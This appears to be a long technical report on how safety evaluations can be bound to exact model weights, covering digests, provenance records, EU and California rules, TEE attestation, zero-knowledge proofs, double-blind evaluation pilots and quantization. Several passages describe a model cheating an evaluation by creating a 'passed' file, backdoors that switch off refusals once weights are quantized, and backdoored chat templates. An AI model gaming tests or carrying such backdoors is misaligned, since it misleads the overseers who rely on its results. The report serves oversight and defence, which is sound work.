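Before release, an engineer searches the log for C's digest. The search returns a provenance statement, which shows that the developer made C from B and 20,000 medical conversations. It returns no evaluation. A report that "the model refused 98% of pathogen questions" would be accurate for B but unsupported for C. The developer could configure its release tool to refuse any artifact that lacks the required tests, so that nobody would have to check for them manually.

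If the developer argues that an older result applies to C, it should do so in a separate signed statement with C as the subject. The statement should reference the older result, give the reason for relying on it, and name the person who accepted that reason.

The filter result carries over most easily, because the filter's digest hasn't changed and the filter never uses the weights. In front of C, it would handle each of the 2,000 prompts as it did before, provided the developer kept the same settings.

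For the hacking tasks, the developer could argue that none of the training between A and C taught hacking. This is plausible but far from certain, since later training can help a model use skills it already has. For example, A may have given up early on tasks that C would finish. The forty tasks are automated and easy to repeat, so the developer has little reason to rely on the argument.

The pathogen result is the hardest to defend because the developer retrained B specifically to make it refuse less in a field close to biology. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that this kind of fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections.

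The number of questions the developer should repeat depends on how low a rate of harmful replies the test needs to confirm. If C answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a harmful reply, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate on questions of that kind is below about 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would give no harmful replies to 300 questions only about one time in 20. After 30 questions without a harmful reply, the rate could still be almost 10%.

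The developer should assume that the outside testers' three attacks still work on C until it has tried them again. Even if all three fail, C may have new weaknesses that the testers never had the chance to find.

The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so repeating everything after each small change could delay a release by a month. It therefore lets signatories keep the parts of an earlier assessment "that are still appropriate" and judge for themselves which parts those are.

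The Code sets a stricter test for treating one model as "similarly safe or safer" than another, a status that exempts a model from outside evaluation. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. And there must be no known difference, including in safety measures, that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially. C might meet the benchmark condition but fail the last one, because the developer changed C's refusals on purpose.

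B probably couldn't serve as the comparison anyway. Unless a reference model was on the market before the Code was published, it must have been through a full risk assessment, and the EU's AI Office must have received a report on it. Developers would rarely have sent the Office a report on an unreleased checkpoint.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a useful compromise. A developer following it would run lighter, possibly automated tests after every post-training phase, so C would have at least one result of its own. METR does not present the template as its view of an ideal framework.

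### Which snapshots testers have used

Published accounts of real evaluations show the same mixture of checkpoints. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) draws on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its testing. Anthropic made an early version available internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement on 7 April.

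Anthropic also tested "helpful-only" snapshots, which lack the usual safeguards. In a trial on virology protocols, it compared people using one of these snapshots with people using an older model, Opus 4.6, and people with no AI help. It also ran tests of safeguard evasion and influence operations on helpful-only variants to measure raw capability.

Testing a helpful-only snapshot is sensible, because evaluators learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses every question. But the snapshot has different weights from the public model, and the developer never intends to ship it, so a rule requiring every test to name the released digest would be too strict. Applying the snapshot's results to the public model always depends on an argument that the two share the same underlying abilities. With a digest for each snapshot and a provenance record linking them, readers could at least see how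 closely the two are related.

Outside testers have also worked with early versions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, lists the UK AISI's access to an Anthropic model as "an early snapshot" in *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of its safety index. Outside organisations sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings, which Anthropic tried to reproduce and compared with its own results on snapshots and final versions.

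That comparison is the right response when a model keeps changing during evaluation, since it checks whether a finding still holds for the released version. It would be more useful to outsiders if the published account gave each version's digest. "Early snapshot" and "final version" could each describe several checkpoints, so a reader cannot match either one with a file or a later statement. A digest reveals nothing practical about the weights, so secrecy is a poor reason for leaving it out.

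### What developers must do when a model changes

European rules treat a model as more than a set of files. In guidelines on the EU AI Act that METR quotes, the Commission says that later development from the same large pre-training run "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". Under that definition, A, B and C are one model, so a developer could truthfully say that it had assessed "the model" even if its log contained no evaluation of C.

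The Code partly makes up for this by calling for information about versions. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

Signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report that describes the versions they are putting on the market, "including differences in systemic risk mitigations and systemic risks". The report must also compare evaluation scores across versions. Signatories must update the report if they later change the model in a way that materially undermines its safety case. For a deliberate change, the new assessment and the updated report "need to be completed before the change is made available on the market". The Code's examples of changes that could require an update include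 further post-training and more computing power at the time of use.

These commitments are demanding, and the retraining that produced C could well trigger them if B were already on sale. But the chapter never mentions a hash or digest. It requires signatories to keep "a detailed description of the model evaluations conducted" for at least ten years after release, and a developer could meet that requirement while identifying B only by its internal nickname.

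The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* accompanies the Code's transparency chapter. Under "Model authenticity", it asks for evidence of the model's origin, where available, such as "a secure hash" (a digest) for a model distributed as files. This works for models that people download. For a closed model, the form suggests a web address, but the developer can replace the weights behind that address at any time.

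Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), developers must update their model documentation for new versions, keep the old editions for ten years, and ensure that the information is "protected from unintended alterations". Signed statements would meet that standard and also protect against deliberate alterations by anyone without the signing key.

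California's SB 53 is binding law. The governor signed the act and it was filed on 29 September 2025, the date LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives for its chaptering. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, must publish a transparency report when they deploy "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An analysis for the California Legislature describes the report as due before deployment, and Morrison Foerster's article says the law also allows publication at the time of deployment.

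In the example, C would need a report because it is a new model on the market. If the developer retrained C a month after release, the developer would have to decide whether the retrained model was "substantially modified". A few hours of extra training would change the digest completely, but the developer could argue that the model hadn't changed substantially. A digest can prove that a change happened, but someone still has to judge how much the change matters.

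Under SB 53, a large developer could also turn the voluntary practice of recording a digest for every safety evaluation into a legal obligation by promising to do so in its safety framework. Morrison Foerster explains that large developers must publish such a framework and comply with it, and that the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, whose text is substantially the same, sets a minimum standard for these frameworks.

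### Changes that nobody authorised

The Code covers tampering in less detail than theft. Its security commitment covers risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". It addresses unauthorised modification mainly under insider threats, where signatories must reduce the risk of sabotage to model training and use. The measure listed for this is checking training data for signs of tampering, which could catch poisoned data but wouldn't show that somebody had replaced a file of finished weights.

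Another of the Code's security measures could help with that. Signatories are expected to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, or to achieve the same end another way. They are expected to record only the locations, but if they also recorded the digest of each copy, the registry would show which machines held B and which held C, and a periodic check would expose an unexpected file.

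Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of nonbinding recommendations aimed mainly at the US federal government, proposes a more direct rule. Developers would have to report "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification of a covered model's weights" within 15 days of discovering it. The framework would also prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about required evaluations.

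C would not be reportable under the proposed definition, because the developer authorised the retraining and meant no harm. The ban on misleading statements could still apply if the developer knowingly presented B's results as C's. Evaluation records would then be important evidence of what the developer knew about the two checkpoints when it published the report.

### Anthropic's plan for central records

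In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to establish "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" by 1 January 2027. It plans to have AI systems search those records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. The roadmap still listed the goal on 19 October 2026, and its updates up to that date had not marked it as complete.

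Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes roadmap goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" on which the company will openly grade itself. So far, Anthropic has finished a goal on automated security testing ahead of its January 2027 date, but has moved the deadline for the first phase of another security project from May to September 2026.

The published goal doesn't specify whether evaluation runs count as critical activities, or whether each entry would contain a digest. Even without digests, central records would help investigators catch tampering by showing who had worked on a checkpoint and when. But to tie results to a release, the digest has to be recorded at the time of the test, because nobody can compute it once the developer has deleted the checkpoint.

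## Can an outsider check that an evaluation ran on the recorded weights?

A signed evaluation record can be false even if the evaluator is honest. Suppose an evaluator copies checkpoint C's digest from the developer and records that C refused 490 of the 500 pathogen questions. If the developer's servers were running checkpoint B, the record would be false even though its signature was valid.

An outsider who had C's files and the 500 questions could repeat the test. But developers keep their weights secret, and evaluators do the same with their questions because a developer that has seen them can train a model to pass. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights so that it could keep its questions secret.

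An outsider can check the run if the evaluator carries it out inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which also hides the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. Alternatively, the developer can attach a zero-knowledge proof to the model's answers. This requires no special hardware.

### Running the test inside a TEE

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for running safety benchmarks in a TEE. Applied to checkpoint C, it would work like this:

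1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and the 500 questions. The developer sees neither.
2. A TEE starts from a published software image and creates a new key pair. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the public key and a measurement of the image.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the measurement with their reference value. If everything matches, the developer encrypts C so that only this TEE can read it, and the auditor does the same with the code and questions.
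4. The TEE decrypts both uploads and computes their digests.
5. The TEE runs the audit code on C in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither the code nor the model can interfere with the rest of the software. The code outputs a single overall result, 490 refusals.
6. The TEE produces an attestation that links C's digest and the audit's digest to the result, publishes it in a transparency log and shuts down.
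7. When the developer later loads a model into another TEE to serve it, that TEE fetches the audit's attestation from the log and stops if the model's digest is different. Users receive an attestation with each answer, linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The public key has to be inside the attestation in step 2. Otherwise, the cloud operator could send its own key alongside a genuine attestation and decrypt the weights when the developer sent them.

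Limiting the output to one result protects the developer from a malicious auditor. Audit code has access to the model and could try to copy out the weights, but a whole number from 0 to 500 can carry only about nine bits.

The paper's text describes an attestation that covers the model, the audit and the result, but the published pseudocode signs only the digests of the model and the audit and publishes the result separately. An implementer should follow the text, because with the pseudocode somebody could change a result of 490 to 499 without invalidating the signature.

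The protocol also has an optional step for models that are too large for the TEE. A TEE compresses the model and attests that the smaller copy came from the original. The developer can then serve the original and cite the smaller copy's audit as an approximation. The attestation does not show that the original would have got the same audit result.

### How the prototype performed

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight so it would fit. The test used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: multiple-choice questions from MMLU, news articles to summarise from XSum, and user messages from ToxicChat, some of which try to provoke toxic answers.

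The comparison runs used the compressed model on ordinary central processors (CPUs) without a TEE, and the 16-bit model on a GPU, the type of processor that normally runs large models.

| | TEE | CPU, same number of cores | CPU, same hourly price | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
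| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

With 500 questions and an accuracy near 50%, chance can move a score by about four points in either direction. The three compressed-model runs therefore have consistent MMLU scores, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to the model's random choice of words. They attribute the higher scores on the GPU to more precise weights and a different context size, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The TEE itself had no visible effect on the results, but having to use a compressed model probably affected them.

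Schnabl and colleagues summarise the cost of inference in the TEE as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. Their figures show that the 21.7 compares an ordinary CPU with a GPU. Running the model in the TEE cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The TEE cost roughly twice as much as a CPU with the same number of cores because it needed a larger machine.

Even so, a small test of 500 answers, each 200 tokens long, would cost less than six dollars. It would take about 15 hours, though, compared with eight minutes on the GPU, and these figures are for a model far smaller than those at the frontier.

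TEEs that include a GPU should reduce the difference. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times, while Trask and colleagues cite a figure of less than 5% for the H100 from NVIDIA, which sells the chip. Neither team measured the overhead of a GPU TEE in its own experiments.

### Proving each answer

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. Suppose a toy model has two weights, multiplies each by an input and adds the results. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, then gives the answer 31 for the inputs 2 and 5, along with a proof that the committed weights produce that answer. A verifier learns that the weights a and b satisfy 2a + 5b = 31, but not whether they are 3 and 5, 8 and 3, or some other pair.

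*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents an early, general version of this idea for model evaluations. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that is quick to check.

The developer converts the model into a circuit, a fixed list of arithmetic conditions that a correct run must satisfy. A setup step produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them. A digest of the weights serves as the commitment. The developer then runs the model on the test in the normal way and records each question and answer. For each pair, the developer computes a proof that weights with the committed digest give that answer to that question.

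The developer can publish all these proofs as a bundle, from which anyone can calculate the score. Readers can also use the bundle to look for problems that the developer didn't report, such as a face-recognition model that makes more mistakes on some groups of people. But the bundle exposes every answer, and a competitor could use the answers to train an imitation. To avoid this, the developer can produce one further proof that all the individual proofs are valid and together give the stated score. This makes only the score public, but it requires more computation and adds another piece of code to audit.

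A user can connect the score to the model in service by challenging any answer they have received. The developer must then prove that weights with the same digest produce that answer from that prompt. The developer can produce proofs later, so replies aren't delayed. If a provider secretly used another model for one answer in 20, a user who challenged 59 answers at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the other model.

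South and colleagues concede that a successful challenge shows only that the provider has weights that can produce the answer, not that it used them at the time. A provider that used a cheaper model would still pass if that model happened to give the same answer. This matters little for a single answer, and a provider would find it hard to rely on such matches across many varied prompts.

### What the proofs cost, and what followed

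In the 2024 experiments, proofs took too much time and storage to be practical for any language model of useful size. The language model tested was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters. Making one proof took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) and required a 219 GB key. Checking the proof took less than three seconds.

Each proof covered one generated token. A test of 500 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would have taken 16 days if the proofs ran one after another, although many machines could have shared the work. Proofs for an image-generating model with four times as many parameters took only 142 seconds each, because proving time depends on the number of operations and not directly on the number of parameters.

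Researchers have since made such proofs much faster. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for frontier models as not yet available but increasingly plausible in the coming years.

In South and colleagues' scheme, the test is normally public, so a developer could train on it before committing to the weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the questions, so it can't train on them or choose a more convenient checkpoint after seeing them. The developer then computes the score and proves that it came from the committed weights. The auditor accepts the result if the score falls within a range the auditor set in advance. The questions are no longer secret after the test, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model.

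### What each method asks a verifier to trust

A verifier who relies on a TEE has to trust the chip's manufacturer and its handling of the signing keys. The verifier also has to know that the measured software does what its publisher claims, so someone must read the source code and rebuild the image to confirm its digest. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company could break the protection only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer. That is less reassuring for the Nitro prototype, because Amazon supplies both the hardware and the cloud service.

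Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several vendors. A verifier would then need to trust only one of them to believe the result. But every TEE would hold the weights and the questions, so a flaw in any one of them could leak both.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't need to trust a chip or its operator, but does need to trust the mathematics, the software that builds the circuit, and the random numbers used to set up the system. Anyone who kept the secret behind those numbers could forge proofs. South and colleagues use numbers that many people helped generate, and the setup is safe as long as at least one contributor deleted their part of the secret. The circuit also rounds the model's arithmetic, so the proof applies to a slightly different calculation from the one an ordinary server runs.

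For secret tests, a TEE has a clear advantage because it can keep the questions from the developer. In both South and colleagues' scheme and *zkLLMPoT*, the developer computes the proof and so must see the questions. For a public test, a zero-knowledge proof would be preferable if it were fast enough, because it depends on fewer companies.

Like signed records, both methods let a developer publish only its best result. Trask and colleagues mention a frontier laboratory that tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's leaderboard, and published the top score. The laboratory could have obtained 27 valid proofs and still published only one. The remedy is again to log each run before it starts. This is especially important in the system that Trask and colleagues describe, because whoever hosts the TEE can switch it off during a disappointing run.

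### Pilots with laboratories and government institutes

The pilots have used TEEs. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small 2024 test by Anthropic, the UK AISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own. Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, represented the UK AISI's confidential questions.

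The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on the code and approving it. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the test missed the main goal because neither side had risked anything confidential.

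In 2026, Google DeepMind let outside organisations test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the tests on 27 August. The model ran on an H100 in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts that no model had processed before, taken from MLCommons' safety benchmark AILuminate. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

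Both sides in such a test may have private code as well as private data, so OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets each side hide parts of its code from the other. A checking tool confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the TEE. Both sides must approve before anything runs.

The pilot fell short of this design. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues report that rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew it could not inspect all of the code and accepted this. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the exact operating system that ran in the TEE, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

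Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and checked the evidence. This arrangement gives good protection against accidents, such as test prompts ending up in a training dataset, but much weaker protection against a developer that wants to deceive the evaluator. Google staff also wrote much of the technical report, together with the evaluators and OpenMined, so it is not an independent assessment of the system.

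The pilot also did little to establish which weights AVERI had tested. The technical report describes no published digest of the Gemini weights and no check that Google's public service uses the same ones. An outsider has to take Google's word that the file Google loaded was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Google could partly fix this by having the TEE publish the model's digest with the result, as in Attestable Audits.

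According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run, so the grades did not come from the TEE. This arrangement kept the answers from Google, but readers have to trust AVERI's grading, and the technical report gives no scores.

Larger models will be harder to test this way. The pilot needed only one GPU. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current TEEs as generally unsuitable for frontier models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Trask and colleagues want to extend their system to clusters of many machines, but they see the time people spend on legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle.

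NIST, the US federal standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. ExecutiveGov links the project to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests commercial AI systems for the government.

### A valid proof of a bad test

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes using TEEs when a public agency uses an AI model to score grant applications. Bicakci claims only that attestation can show which model and scoring rules the agency used and that the application was not altered. Attestation cannot show that the score was fair or scientifically correct, and the same limit applies when the model itself is being tested.

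Suppose all 500 pathogen questions are blunt requests in English, and C refuses 490 of them but answers most of the same questions when a user presents them as homework. An attestation or a zero-knowledge proof would correctly confirm the 490 refusals, but the result would still make C look safer than it is.

A leaked test causes a similar problem. If the developer trains C to refuse the leaked questions, C could score 500 out of 500 and remain just as helpful with any others. South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model to do well on a benchmark and then serve that same model. Every cryptographic check would pass. Leaks are common enough to take seriously. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models.

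The model can also cheat on the evaluation, which NIST defines as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. For example, if a coding task counts as solved when a file called "passed" exists, the model might create the file without solving the task, and the TEE would still attest to the success.

Keeping the test questions secret makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the test was any good. South and colleagues describe results on a private benchmark as "information-free in a vacuum". In Attestable Audits, a regulator judges the test and sees the code and questions before the run. South and colleagues suggest that the evaluator could also prove selected facts about a hidden dataset without publishing it.

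Evaluators could go further and publish the audit files, including the questions, once they stop using the test. Anyone could then check the files against the digest in the old attestation. This would come too late for the decision to release that model, but it would show which evaluators' secret tests to trust next time.

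## What happens to a model's identity when its weights are compressed or converted for serving?

Suppose an evaluator has proof that all 500 pathogen questions ran on checkpoint C. The proof contains the digest of C's 16-bit files. The serving team then rounds the weights to 4 bits so the model fits on fewer processors, and users get their answers from the rounded copy, Q. Because Q has a different digest, a server configured to load only evaluated files would reject it, even though everyone acted honestly. If the developer turns off the check so the server can load Q, the server will accept any other file too.

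### How an honest conversion changes the files

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few allowed values, 16 of them with 4 bits. For example, to convert a block of four weights (0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and 0.26), the conversion tool picks a scale for the block, here 0.1, and stores each weight as a whole number of steps: 7, −3, 1 and 3. When the model runs, the server multiplies these numbers by the scale and gets 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.3.

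Suppose these weights produce the score for "cannot" as the next word, and their inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 1. The original weights give 0.65 and the rounded ones give 0.70. If the best alternative, "sure", scores 0.40, both versions output "cannot". If "sure" scores 0.68, the original outputs "sure" and the rounded copy outputs "cannot".

Most next-token choices are not close enough for compression to change them, so most answers stay similar. But compression shrinks a trillion-parameter model from 2 TB to a little over 500 GB and changes the digest of every weight file.

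Schnabl and colleagues measured the effect of compression by running their benchmarks on 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the same Llama model. Among the multiple-choice answers that their software could read, the 4-bit version got 56.2% right and the 8-bit version 57.5%. Out of 500 prompts, the 4-bit version gave toxic answers to 12 and the 8-bit version to 11. The 2-bit version lost accuracy mainly because more of its answers were unreadable.

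Splitting a model across several processors doesn't have to change any weights. The developer cuts the large tables of weights, called tensors, into pieces and saves a file for each processor. The new files have new digests, but a verifier who has a digest of each original tensor can reassemble the pieces and check them against those digests. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and type of processors can affect a model's replies, so they may still vary a little.

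An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a larger model. If the developer merges the adapter by adding its values to the model's weights, the digests change. If the developer keeps it in a separate file, the base model's digest stays the same even though the behaviour changes, so a record that names only the base model is misleading.

Converting a model to another file format may change only its metadata. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) converted a small Qwen model to GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers. They reproduced the published 16-bit file exactly when they used the same converter release as the publisher. A newer release wrote identical weights but different metadata, which is enough to change the file's digest.

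### Why similar scores are not enough

It would be unsafe for the developer to treat Q as equivalent to C just because their benchmark scores are within a point or two. An attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once somebody quantizes it. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that researchers demonstrated this with image classifiers in 2021 and with language models in 2024. The person who quantizes the model may be honest and unaware that the conversion triggers the bad behavior.

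Seo and colleagues tested four small language models with backdoors of this kind. The versions designed to stop refusing harmful requests refused most of them at full precision but complied with most of them after quantization. Scores on MMLU fell by only 0.8 to 3.7 points, which a developer could easily mistake for the normal effect of rounding.

Egashira and colleagues extended the attack to GGUF files in 2025. Liu and Tsai ran the public code on a very small model and did not get a working backdoor, so the attack may not be easy to reproduce everywhere.

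Several defences for language models appeared in 2026. Some have to be tuned by measuring whether the attack still works, which a defender can't do without knowing what the hidden behaviour is. Seo and colleagues found that an attack of a different design largely defeated the earlier defences. Their own method, which restores part of the full-precision calculation, still worked, but they tested it only on models with about 3 billion parameters or fewer. Repairing a model also produces a new set of files, which no earlier evaluation covers.

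*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) recommends checking an adapter with both the full-precision model and the exact quantized model that will run it.

To carry out these attacks, an attacker must control the full-precision weights or the adapter. A company that downloads models from strangers is therefore exposed, while a developer that converts its own checkpoint is at less risk unless an insider or intruder has interfered with training. In both cases, a safety test at full precision does not test how the quantized copy behaves.

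### Evaluating the served files

The simplest remedy is to convert the model before evaluating it. The evaluation record then contains the converted model's digest, and the approval and the server's attestation can contain the same digest. The tests are also as likely to find a backdoor activated by quantization as to find any other backdoor.

The developer has to decide how to convert the model before testing begins, which may be inconvenient for a serving team still looking for savings. There may also be several versions to test. One publisher offers a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters in 23 quantized forms, each with its own digest, and a developer is unlikely to commission two weeks of outside testing for each one.

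A reasonable compromise is to fully evaluate the version that most users will get and run automated tests on the others. The developer should compare the versions' answers question by question. If C and Q each refused 490 of the 500 pathogen questions but failed on a different ten, their totals would match even though 20 results had changed.

Outside testers who can reach the model only through the developer's servers may already be testing Q without knowing it. If the developer gives them C's digest for their report, the report will identify the wrong files, even if the developer later serves the files they tested to the public.

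### Repeating the conversion

If the conversion always produced the same bytes from the same inputs, anyone with C's files could repeat it and check that the result had Q's digest. Software distributors already check packages this way. In one version of Debian, a widely used operating system, more than 96% of packages come out identical when rebuilt.

Publishers of quantized models rarely record in full how they converted them. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 of which contained model weights. None recorded the full set-up used for the conversion, including the compiler and processor type. Only 19 named the release of llama.cpp, the software that usually does the conversion. The original weights and any calibration data appeared to be available for 148 of the repositories, so missing source files were a smaller problem.

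They then tried to recreate eight files from four Qwen repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. The published information was enough to recreate only one. With two further details, they reproduced seven of the eight on an x86 processor, the usual type in PCs and servers.

The first detail was the list of precisions for individual tensors. A file labelled "Q4_K_M" stores most weights in 4 bits, but its publisher may keep some tensors at higher precision, and these choices don't always match the tool's standard settings for that label. For the model with 23 quantized forms, Liu and Tsai recreated all 23 with the list and none from the label alone.

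The second was a compiler setting that controls rounding. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and has to compute 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it does both operations in one step and rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. A difference like this can change the scale the tool picks for a block, and therefore the stored weights.

When Liu and Tsai switched off the one-step operation, an Apple computer and an x86 machine produced identical files in all four formats they compared. In their test, the model's prediction error was 0.06% higher with the operation off, a difference that could be due to chance. By September 2026, llama.cpp still had not switched the operation off by default.

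Calibration statistics are harder to reproduce. Some conversions use them to estimate which weights matter most, and the publisher gathers them by running the model on sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics from the same model and text, and none of the 186 entries exactly matched the originals. Converting the model with the recomputed statistics changed 141 of its 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to repeat the conversion therefore has to supply the file of calibration statistics and record its digest.

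Accepting small differences would leave room for tampering that only an exact match can rule out. Under Liu and Tsai's statistical tests, a verifier who didn't know the publisher's set-up would have to tolerate nearly two million small changes in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Liu and Tsai also made a targeted edit that changed the model's next word and passed all of their tests.

For a closed model, only people who have the weights can repeat the conversion, such as a second team at the developer or a government institute with its own copy. Liu and Tsai also left out methods that quantize on GPUs, which may not give the same bytes each time.

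### Converting inside a TEE

A TEE can also do the conversion, as in the optional conversion step of Attestable Audits. The developer uploads C as it would for an audit. The TEE quantizes it, returns Q in encrypted form and publishes an attestation containing the digests of both versions. A reader can use this attestation to link an evaluation of C to an attestation from a server running Q, even if the conversion would give slightly different bytes on another machine.

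The published design attests only to the two digests and the software image, which identifies the conversion tool. If the developer can choose settings or supply calibration data when the tool runs, the attestation should include those too.

Schnabl and colleagues call an audit of the small version a "valid approximation" for the large one. Their benchmark results make this plausible for ordinary models at 4 or 8 bits, but the approximation doesn't hold if the developer might be dishonest, because they could design the two versions to behave differently. Liu and Tsai reach the same conclusion about their own method. Repeating a conversion or attesting to it doesn't expose a malicious original, because the conversion itself is faithful.

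A developer without a TEE can still sign a statement that Q came from C. The Coalition for Secure AI says that producers must sign every derived model, including quantized ones, and proposes provenance claims that name the process and its inputs. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) gives a template that contains the digests of the original, the result and the conversion tool, along with the rounding error in each layer. Sharif suggests rejecting a model if the errors exceed a limit. This is an individual proposal that no standards body has adopted.

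The template's digest identifies the tool but can't be used to build an equivalent one for a different machine, and the template has no field for calibration data. A small targeted edit could also stay below the error limit. Because of these gaps, readers still have to trust whoever signed the statement.

The best combination for a closed model is probably to test refusals and other safeguards on Q and use an attested conversion to link Q to earlier work on C. That work might include capability tests, where a small loss of accuracy matters less.

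### Listing what lies outside the weights

Several other components can change an answer while every weight stays the same. A release manifest can list them next to the weights:

| Component | What it affects | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | How the software marks instructions and user messages for the model | Digest of the template |
| System prompt | The standing instructions in each conversation | Digest, with a random value added if the text is secret |
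| Adapters | The model's behaviour on top of the base weights | Digest of each adapter, and whether it is merged |
| Filters | Which prompts reach the model and which answers reach the user | Digest and blocking threshold of each filter |
| Router | Which model answers a request | Digest of the rules and of every artifact they can select |
| Decoding settings | Randomness, length of answers and reasoning time | Exact values or a permitted range |

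The chat template is easy to overlook because it is usually a short text stored with the model. Liu and Tsai cite two research groups that planted backdoors in chat templates in 2026 without changing the weights. An OMS signature covers the template if it is in the model's folder, but system prompts, filters and routing rules are often kept elsewhere. Sharif's sample deployment statement includes the weights, the hardware and a signing key, but has no field for system prompts, filters or routing rules.

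Decoding settings can determine what a test can find. In the toxicity test, Schnabl and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens. A service that allows several thousand tokens could give detailed harmful instructions that such a test would cut short.

Filters change more often than weights. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to keep controls they can update quickly, such as input filtering and output moderation, because retraining may lag behind new threats. The manifest should therefore have a separate digest for each component. When the developer replaces a filter, it signs a new manifest with the same weight digest and a new filter digest. Tests of the model alone still apply, but the developer has to repeat the run of 2,000 harmful prompts on the new filter.

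Customers may also be able to set the temperature or write their own system prompt. The manifest can then give only the permitted range of settings, and evaluators should test those most likely to weaken the model's refusals.

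## How can an inference server prove which weights it has loaded?

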